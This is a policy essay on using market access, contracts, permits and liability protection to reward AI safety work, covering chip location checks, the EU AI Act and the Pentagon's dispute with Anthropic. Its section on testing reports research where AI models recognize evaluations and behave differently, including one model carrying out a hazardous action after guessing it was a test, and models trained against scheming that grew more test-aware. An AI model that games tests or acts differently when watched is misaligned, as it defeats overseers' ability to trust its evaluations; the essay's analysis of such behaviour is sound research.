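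CSIS is more doubtful and would prefer to give faster access to buyers who verify their chips voluntarily. Its main concern is that customers may distrust a compulsory tracking feature as a tool of the American government and turn to suppliers elsewhere, as it thinks happened with the Clipper chip. The Chinese regulator complained about the H20 before any location requirement existed, so even a proposal can do some damage. But China already wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips and might have complained about something else. The reaction of customers in Malaysia or the Emirates would be better evidence. G42's choice suggests that some will accept a good deal of American supervision to get the best chips.

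Some of CSIS's technical objections are weaker. The proxies and artificial delays that it warns smugglers could use to fool the checks would only delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to get the chip's secret key and answer from somewhere closer to Singapore. CSIS also points out that major design changes take two to three years, much longer than the original six-month deadline, but that would matter for new hardware, not for a firmware update.

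Its best technical point is that a chip that stays in Singapore can still serve a Chinese military contractor, but Congress would need other rules to address that problem whether it required location checks or rewarded them.

The two approaches can also work together. In July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggested faster licensing for chips with stronger features than the basic requirement. The June 2026 amendment also directed the department to develop incentives for such features and to consider allowing chips that had them to be exported to more countries. This division is sensible because every company would have to meet the cheap basic requirement, while those that did the harder research could be rewarded for it. But neither text guaranteed a particular reward, so chipmakers couldn't have estimated its value.

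### What Nvidia built while Congress debated

In December 2025, about seven months after the bill was introduced, Nvidia announced software that lets data center operators monitor all their Nvidia chips from one place. It reports temperature, power use and location, among other things, and can estimate location from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia had argued publicly that summer against built-in kill switches and backdoors, and it stressed that the software was optional and couldn't switch a chip off.

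Nobody had offered Nvidia wider exports in return for this. The timing suggests that the threat of a rule helped, especially since the Trump administration's AI plan had also called for exploring location verification that July. A company that expects a requirement has reason to show that a mild, voluntary version works, because lawmakers may then copy it instead of writing a harsher one.

However, Nvidia may have built most of the software anyway, because operators with thousands of expensive chips want to know which ones are overheating or idle. Businesses in the 1990s similarly wanted spare keys for their own files. Adding location to the information the software already collects takes little extra work.

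The voluntary version was also of little use against smuggling, because smugglers could choose not to install it. Nvidia did not require foreign neoclouds to use the tool until late November 2026, when the Chip Security Act was close to passing. The pressure therefore seems to have had more effect on who had to use the tool than on what Nvidia invented.

The harder features are a better test of what a threatened rule can do. CNAS's tamper-proof module would take much longer to develop and has far less commercial use. Nvidia announced nothing like it in response to the bill, and later versions of the bill gave the company little reason to do so because they made stronger features optional.

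## AI developers: the European market, government contracts and public land

AI developers can usually release a model in most of the world without government permission, whereas chipmakers need a license to export their best chips to many countries. The Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced models, but the US government never enforced it. Governments therefore have few restrictions they can lift in exchange for safety work by developers. They can instead offer access to a regulated market, government contracts, land and permits for data centers, or protection from lawsuits.

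### Selling models in Europe

The European Union's AI Act has set conditions for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2, 2025. A developer must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

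Unlike a drug company, the developer needs no approval before it starts selling. The European Commission enforces the duties afterwards, under powers that took effect in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Withdrawal is potentially a much larger penalty than the fine. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU (an invented figure), losing that market for a year would cost it sales worth nearly seven times the maximum fine. But European companies that had built products on the model would suffer too, so the Commission would probably hesitate to order a withdrawal, as the US government would have hesitated to close car factories in 1973. A fine is a more credible threat because customers keep the model. If the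 developer has let people download the weights, a recall can't retrieve those copies.

A developer can show that it meets its duties by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to set out how they will assess and reduce severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, and to report on each covered model to the Commission's AI Office. In return, the Commission offers them less paperwork and more legal certainty, because officials will mainly check whether they follow the code. It can also count their commitments in their favor when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign must prove compliance another way and can expect more questions.

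OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The signatures are weak evidence of new safety work, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published their own safety frameworks. For those three, the main change is that a regulator can now check whether they keep their commitments.

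An Italian case from before the Act is better evidence that losing a market can lead a company to change its product. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. But these additions were easy to make and needed no research.

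Some companies have reacted to European rules by staying away for a while:

- Google brought its Bard chatbot to the EU in July 2023, about four months after its American release, once it had dealt with the Irish privacy regulator's concerns.
- Apple held back AI features from European iPhones in 2024, blaming a competition law.
- Meta withheld Llama models that could handle images that same year, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.
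- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in Europe in February 2025, more than two months late.

These events all happened before the AI Act's duties for models began, so they are better evidence about European law in general than about the Act. They also show that a developer can split the market by blocking European users or excluding them in a license, which costs almost nothing. Safety testing is harder to confine to Europe, because the model a developer tests for European customers is usually the same one it sells everywhere else.

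The Act comes closer to drug approval in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Before selling one, a company must manage its risks, make human oversight possible and complete a formal assessment. Most of these duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that had prepared on time had paid for work that slower competitors could now put off. The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

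### The US government as a customer

Federal agencies generally use a cloud service only after it is authorized under FedRAMP. An independent assessor checks the service against a list of security controls, which is longer for more sensitive data. Once the service is authorized, other agencies can rely on that authorization. In August 2025 FedRAMP began prioritizing AI chatbots that offered certain features, such as a guarantee that each agency's data would stay separate. The reward is faster review, as with a priority review voucher, but it applies only to the product that earned it, so it can't be worth more than that product's government sales.

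Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance only after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June 2025 its model Claude also received authorization at the high FedRAMP level and at two of the Pentagon's own levels. These checks mainly protect the government's data, so a model could pass all of them and still give a terrorist useful advice.

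Government contracts also set conditions. Under White House rules from April 2025, vendors need consent before they train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data. President Trump's July 2025 order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, which is much harder to test than encryption. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. That term stops developers from forbidding uses that the law allows, and it sets no safety requirement for the model.

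### Why the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon granted the security approvals with these limits in place. In July 2025 it also gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

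The limits existed only as promises in a contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

That fall, while the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

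On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from other agencies and from the military's partners. Hegseth also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on February 26.

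The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on March 3. It was the first American company to receive the designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

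The government's best argument is that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, says a company can't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The worry had some basis. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, says Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could hardly depend on such a call during an operation.

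But the Pentagon could have kept Anthropic out of military decisions by buying from another company, and nobody disputed that it was free to do so. Barring its contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic did nothing more to achieve that.

### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit. The courts disagreed for months. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's ban and the first designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk, this left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

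The final rulings also differed:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
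| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no chance to respond first, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a saboteur. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models.

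The government's behavior also didn't fit its stated fear. On March 4, a day after the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new model Mythos.

The D.C. Circuit's majority interpreted the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that shapes a product to deny the government some use of it can therefore be a risk even if its motives are good. Anthropic can't access deployed models, but the majority answered that it trains each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. The majority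 also held that any failure to give notice was harmless, because Anthropic later got a chance to object and failed to change Hegseth's mind.

The two courts could both be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk, because the laws they applied define it differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin's explanation is more convincing for the ban on contractors, which Hegseth announced in a post attacking the company's "arrogance" and ideology. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, and a refused contract term is a plausible reason for that exclusion.

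The majority's argument about new versions is too broad, however, because every developer shapes its models through training and could withhold a use from the next version. Anthropic differed in saying openly which uses it would refuse. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage, not "honest and upfront" limits in a contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint, although CCIA is a trade group for technology companies and had supported Anthropic in court.

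On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases in eight years are only limited evidence. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

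For a developer deciding whether to invest in government work, the order of events matters as much as the outcome. Vetting for one clearance alone took Anthropic 18 months, and everyone knew its limits on Claude's use when it won its approvals. The Pentagon then demanded better terms, which is hold-up, though Anthropic could still sell Claude elsewhere. The dispute also gives other developers a reason not to write limits into their contracts, or at least not to defend them in public. A developer that agrees with the Pentagon that the government should decide such limits loses nothing, but one that thinks its model isn't ready for some task now has a reason to keep quiet.

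### Federal land and faster permits

On January 14, 2025, a week before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three federal sites each where companies could build large AI data centers. Developers were short of such sites, and the government would also help with permits and connections to the electricity grid. In return, the companies would pay for everything, supply enough clean power to match what they used, follow security standards for their buildings, computers and supply chains, and help assess the national security risks of the models they developed there.

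The order asked departments to choose companies by mid-2025 so that the data centers could be running by the end of 2027. In April the Energy Department, by then under Trump, listed 16 possible sites. On July 23 Trump revoked the order and replaced it with one that speeds up permits for large data centers, for example those with at least $500 million of investment or a new power demand above 100 megawatts. The Energy Department chose four of its sites the next day. A large enough project could now qualify without the company promising to test its models or protect them from theft. As with the location checks in the Diffusion Rule, the government dropped the security conditions before anyone could see whether they worked.

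Land alone would have been a weak reward, because a developer that disliked the conditions could build on private land, as most do. Faster access to power and permits is the more valuable part of the offer, because these are harder to get. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, Burga's think tank, proposed "special compute zones", where data centers that met strict security requirements would get faster permits and other help.

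The reward could be very large. If a data center made $2 billion a year in profit (an invented figure), opening it six months earlier would be worth about $1 billion, enough to pay for a good deal of security. This assumes that the extra months don't come off the end of its life.

Governments would also know roughly what security to ask for. In 2024 the research organization RAND described five levels of protection for model weights, the highest of which should stop most attacks by the most capable governments. RAND thought developers would need years of work and government help to reach that level. Developers already want to keep competitors from stealing their models, so they would probably pay for the lower levels without being offered a faster permit. The offer would therefore improve security most if it required the higher levels.

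The difficulty is that the developer gets its permit before it builds anything. Once the data center is running, officials can't take back the months the developer saved, and they would be reluctant to shut the center down over a missing safeguard. They could instead inspect the design before issuing the permit and let the operator switch on the computers in stages as it passes each test. The Commission has no similar option for models under the AI Act, because developers can release them without prior permission.

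### Protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House for part of 2025, has proposed a reward that costs the government almost nothing. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball suggests that a government commission should license private organizations to write safety and security standards. A developer could choose to meet one organization's standards and undergo a yearly check. In return, people harmed by its customers' misuse of a model could not sue the developer for damages.

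The protection would have limits:

- It would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers.
- It would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a system that escapes during testing and starts defrauding people.
- It could shrink or end for very large harms, for example above $500 million of property damage.
- A developer would lose it by failing to meet the standards.
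- Every developer that an organization had certified would lose it if the commission revoked that organization's license for negligence.

Ball compares developers to phone companies, which fraud victims can't sue just because a swindler used a telephone. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary fraud but weaker when a developer could easily have prevented the harm, because a phone company has no comparable way to block dangerous requests.

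The reward could also weaken developers' incentive to be careful, because certification would bring f, the share of the harm that a company pays for in the first section's model, close to zero for most misuse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a $10 million safeguard would prevent $30 million of expected harm. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would install the safeguard, but a certified one would install it only if the standards required it or customers wanted it. If courts would rarely hold developers liable anyway, the protection removes little of this incentive but is also worth little to developers. Its value to developers and the incentive it removes both grow as liability becomes more likely.

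So the standards have to achieve more than the lawsuits they replace. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) write that when a technology's future is uncertain, economic theory supports liability after harm considerably more than bans or restrictions in advance. They would restrict AI in advance only to prevent specific, foreseeable harms. But they point out that heavy liability can discourage useful experiments, because a company pays for the damage while others enjoy much of the benefit. That supports some protection from liability, at least for developers whose safeguards work.

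Nuclear power is a cautionary precedent. The United States subsidized the industry's liability insurance in the 1950s, when engineers were still exploring dozens of reactor types. By 1962, Bryan and Teodoridis write, the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors came to dominate, although even then people didn't consider them the most promising design for safety or efficiency. Ball wants several competing standards organizations partly to avoid a single rule for everyone. Competition may help, but an organization that has to defend its license would still find it safer to certify familiar methods than new ones.

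The rule about revoking a certifier's license would encourage developers to choose a careful one. It would also punish careful developers for a certifier's mistakes with other clients, much as a good Cambodian factory could lose its share of the quota bonus because others mistreated their workers. If most of the leading developers used the same certifier, the commission would be reluctant to remove the protection from all of them at once.

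### How much each reward is worth

In February 2026, shortly before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Comparing each reward with that figure gives a rough idea of how much it would matter to a leading developer. Several of the figures below are invented, because companies and governments haven't published real ones.

| What is at stake | Amount | Compared with $14 billion a year |
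|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon agreement | Up to $200 million in sales over two years | 0.7 percent a year |
| Sales that Anthropic feared losing if all the government's measures stood | "Multiple billions" in 2026, so at least $2 billion | 14 percent or more |
| The maximum fine under the AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide revenue | $420 million |
| The whole EU market | A fifth of sales (invented) | $2.8 billion a year |
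| Opening a large data center six months early | $1 billion in profit, once (invented) | 7 percent |
| Protection from a 1 percent yearly chance of a $5 billion judgment | $50 million a year (invented) | 0.4 percent |

Some of these amounts are sales and others are profits or costs, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Anthropic was also growing quickly, so fixed sums such as the Pentagon agreement matter less each year.

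Federal contracts are small for a company of this size. Anthropic and OpenAI offered their chatbots to agencies for $1 in August 2025, so they evidently wanted something other than immediate revenue, such as future business or a good reputation. Even if all $200 million of the Pentagon agreement had been profit, it would only just have covered the $200 million security feature in the first section's example, assuming no risk of failing the test or of a broken promise.

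The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic with much larger losses because so many other companies work for the military. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion after the designation. One partner, which had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the FDA, an agency with no part in the dispute.

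## When the condition raises safety and when it backfires

A company that wants market access can build the safety feature the government asked for, or it can build something cheaper that passes the same test. Suppose a real feature passes with probability a, an imitation passes with probability b, and the real one costs d more. As in the first section's investment condition, V is the extra profit from access and p is the chance that the government keeps its promise. The company builds the real feature instead of the imitation only if

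p(a − b)V > d

Volkswagen's engineers had pushed b close to one, so their diesel cars gained almost nothing in the laboratory from being clean on the road.

### A test that imitations fail

In a hypothetical case, V is $1 billion, p is 0.5 and a is 0.9. The real feature costs $200 million and the imitation $50 million, so d is $150 million. If 70 percent of imitations pass, the real feature raises the company's expected profit from access by $100 million, which is less than d, so the company does better with the imitation. If 30 percent pass, the real feature adds $300 million, and the company builds it.

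| Chance that an imitation passes (b) | The company builds the real feature if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | No value of p is high enough |
| 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 (below this it builds nothing) |

Better tests and more believable promises increase each other's effect, because the advantage of the real feature depends on p multiplied by the gap between a and b. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds $20 million to that advantage when b is 0.7, but $60 million when b is 0.3. A company that doubts the promise also has more reason to choose the imitation, because it loses less on the imitation if the government backs out.

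Letting companies retake the test can make it ineffective. If each attempt is free and independent of the last, an imitation with a 30 percent chance of passing will pass at least once in four attempts 76 percent of the time. The real feature will almost certainly pass too, so the gap between their chances of passing shrinks from 60 percentage points to 24. The real feature is then worth only $120 million more than the imitation, and the company goes back to imitating.

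The agency could instead fine companies that fail the test. When b is 0.7, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to make the company build the real feature. But the test wrongly fails one real feature in ten, so an honest company would also have a 10 percent chance of being fined.

### Naming a design or naming a result

An agency can require a specific design, such as a chip that answers timed messages using a secret key. Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a chip has that design, so few companies will pass without it. But a company with a better idea can't earn the reward by using it instead, and if the required design turns out to be weak, every company that met the condition will have the same weakness.

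Alternatively, the agency can name a result and let companies find the cheapest way to achieve it. The 1970 car law limited grams of pollution per mile, and carmakers chose the catalytic converter themselves. A similar condition for chips might be that no more than one in a hundred can be smuggled without the exporter noticing within a month. This would be harder to measure than car exhaust, because nobody can count the smuggled chips that went unnoticed. The agency would have to hire people to try to smuggle chips, and judge the feature by how often they succeeded.

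An agency that rewards research almost has to specify a result, because it can't describe a design that nobody has invented. But good tests are least likely to exist for new kinds of features. The 2016 encryption rule avoided this problem by accepting either a named standard or anything that worked at least as well, which was possible because the standard already existed.

### What tests can establish about AI

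Some of the properties that governments might want to reward are much easier to test than others:

| Property | A possible test | Could an imitation pass? |
|---|---|---|
| A chip is within a certain distance | Time its reply to a message that only the chip's secret key can answer | Rarely, unless someone copies the key |
| A chip resists tampering | Pay skilled attackers to break it | Sometimes, if they lack time or equipment |
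| A model refuses dangerous requests | Try requests that the developer hasn't seen | Often, if they resemble requests used in training |
| A model behaves as well in ordinary use as in tests | Disguise the tests as ordinary use | Often, if the disguise is poor |
| A developer follows its own safety procedures | Inspect its records and interview its staff | Easily, if the procedures ask for little |

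*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. If they also behave differently when they detect a test, good results may not predict how they behave with customers. Volkswagen needed engineers to write software that recognized a test, but an AI model can learn to recognize one during training without anyone at the company intending it.

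*SayDo* (2026) gives some idea of how much an agency could underestimate unsafe behavior when a model suspects it is being tested. It covers hazardous tasks, some in a single exchange and some in which the model controls a simulated robot step by step. Among the runs with visible reasoning, models mentioned that they might be in a test in 19 percent of the single exchanges and 6 percent of the robot runs. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs where it mentioned a possible test and 39 percent of the others. An agency that saw only the runs where the model mentioned a test would underestimate its rate of unsafe behavior in the others by more than a third.

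The comparison doesn't prove that recognizing a test made the model safer, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests. In one run, the model's reasoning included a description of the task as a simulated test and a guess that a hazardous pour was the expected action. The model then carried out the pour. The reasoning summaries from Claude Fable 5.2 showed no sign of test recognition, but summaries can leave things out.

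Training a model to behave better can make its safety test results less reliable. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, trained models not to scheme. Afterwards, the models acted in secret less often, but they also showed more awareness of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from recognizing the tests. A developer that earned market access with such results could honestly believe it had built a real safety feature, even if it had not.

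An agency can make its tests harder to recognize. Li and colleagues' tool measures how easily models detect a particular test, so the agency could drop the tests that models detect most easily. But the agency couldn't safely rely on a single score for a model's general ability to detect tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six measures of this ability in open models and finds that they are barely correlated. It recommends varying the templates and rewriting test questions to look like ordinary use.

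Keeping the questions secret also helps, but keeping the standard secret can backfire. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for vetting advanced models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and had no plans to publish it. Only a select group of companies would know the details. This is close to the worst arrangement for a reward, because the companies with the most reason to game the framework can study it, while smaller developers can't prepare for it and outside researchers can't look for its flaws.

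Tests of AI models are not yet reliable enough to justify large rewards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that there is currently no way to confidently verify AI companies' safety and security claims. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal framework's severe-risk tests, outside audits and safety condition for selling to the government depend on prerequisites the proposal doesn't state. A government could reasonably start with smaller rewards for properties it can test, such as a chip's location, and wait for better testing methods before offering large rewards for a model's good behavior.

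### The audits that Illinois will require

Illinois will test companies' procedures instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

Each developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, which include following its own framework. The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of such models, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer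 must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit should catch a developer that ignores its own promises. But the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer can pass by carefully following a weak framework. A developer with a strong framework could even have a reason to weaken it, because each extra promise is one more that the auditor might find broken. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the maximum penalty for failing to follow the framework as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

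Developers can sell in Illinois without passing the audit. From 2027 a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate an advanced model there, but the statement covers things like business names and owners. The penalty for operating without a statement is only $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed. A government that wanted to reward safety with market access could use the audits as its test, but it would first have to set a minimum standard for the frameworks.

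Audits may spread, which would give other governments a similar option. DLA Piper (2026) reports that two members of Congress have published a draft bill that would have the federal government license organizations to audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

### Paying auditors to look hard

An auditor also needs a reason to do the job well. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Good auditing costs more than token auditing. The government can't tell which it is getting, but the companies see how good their auditor is before deciding whether to develop their AI safely.

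In this model, paying auditors for each violation they catch can destroy the market for good audits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful auditing costs $1 million more than token auditing and the government pays $3 million per violation caught. Companies behave well when they see a careful auditor, so the careful auditor catches nothing and earns nothing to cover the extra $1 million. A token auditor also catches nothing but avoids that cost. Auditors therefore stop investing in better methods, and companies cut corners.

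Bova recommends paying auditors every time unless evidence emerges that they missed a violation they should have caught. If the payment is $2 million, a careful auditor keeps $1 million after costs. An auditor that makes a token effort expects to keep less than that only if the government is more likely than not to discover what it missed. The government therefore still has to watch the companies itself, which Bova accepts.

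Illinois follows half of this advice. Its auditors are paid regardless of what they find, but the penalties that Morrison Foerster lists apply to developers, and a lenient auditor can hope to be hired again next year. If an agency used auditors to certify chips for export, it could hold back part of their fee for a few years and keep that money if someone broke a feature the auditors should have known was weak.

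In Bova's results, the benefits weaken when only about ten firms dominate the market. Even fewer companies build the most advanced AI models. Careful auditing can also slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

### More money for companies in a race

Even if a feature is tested perfectly, market access could still raise or lower overall safety, because an AI developer can spend the profits on anything, including building more powerful models sooner.

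Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but takes longer. A catastrophe hurts every company, including any that dropped out of the race.

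As the number of companies grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Beyond a critical market size, companies expect AGI to do them more harm than good, but they keep racing because dropping out wouldn't protect them from a rival's catastrophe. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, where companies have a prize worth protecting, the extra resources can also improve safety, but above it they increase the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

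A reward that brings in money could therefore improve safety if it went to a few companies, and reduce it if it went to many. The fixed cost of meeting a safety condition might help here by keeping smaller companies out, although it also hurts customers by reducing competition. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. With chip exports, the reward goes to a company that isn't itself in the race, but wider exports can give more developers the means to join, which makes the race more dangerous in this model.

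It is hard to tell which side of the critical size the real industry is on. The model also describes a general trade-off between speed and safety, while a promise of market access can require a particular safety feature before the company gets any money. The benefit of that requirement might outweigh the harm from faster development, but the government has to compare the two.

Gan applies the race model from the first section to a real case of safety conditions without a speed limit. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord committing them to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't slow the race in the model, because each lab still gains as much from going faster. Labs in the model normally spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety. Making them all spend 25 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, whereas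 a common rule on speed cuts it to 4 percent. These figures depend on the assumed 75 percent baseline, but they suggest that a reward for safety spending alone could leave most of the danger in place.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a related result with two companies that can race, slow down or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible once their technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Even if safety research moves almost as fast as the technology can, it remains a stable outcome for both companies to race at full speed. The companies can also settle into pausing when they are level and only slightly past the safe point. A government could encourage this by making market access depend on pausing at that point, since rewarding better safety research wouldn't rule out a race.

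### Cheaper computing power

A government can also reward companies by making computing power cheaper or easier to get, for example with faster permits for data centers. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model how its price affects safety. Each company buys computing power and divides it between performance, p, and safety, s (not the p and s used earlier for promises and tests):

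p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the company is. The exponents α and β determine how quickly safety and performance grow with computing power, and θ determines how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A company's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

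When the companies are identical, cheaper computing power reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1. If a company doubles its computing power for both purposes, s rises by 19 percent when θ is 0.5 but falls by 29 percent when θ is 2. A company could offset the fall by shifting more computing power to safety, but competition discourages this.

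A faster permit is a good reward if safety research keeps up with performance, but dangerous otherwise. This result applies less directly to a cash reward, because a lump sum doesn't make additional chips cheaper.

Giving the reward to only one company changes the result. A large enough subsidy puts that company so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety without worrying about its rivals, and the risk of disaster falls toward zero. But a modest subsidy may only make the race closer or faster. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing a company that is much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helps, while subsidizing one that is only somewhat more concerned often does harm. Picking one company and favoring it enormously would be awkward for a government. The results come from solving the model on a computer for chosen parameter values, and they assume that the prize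 for winning stays the same size however good the winning system is.

### A rule for one company that lets another relax

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when a safety rule applies to only one of these companies. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety and performance. The second company then adds to both, and the two share the revenue. In this model, a weak rule on the second company can make the product less safe than no rule at all.

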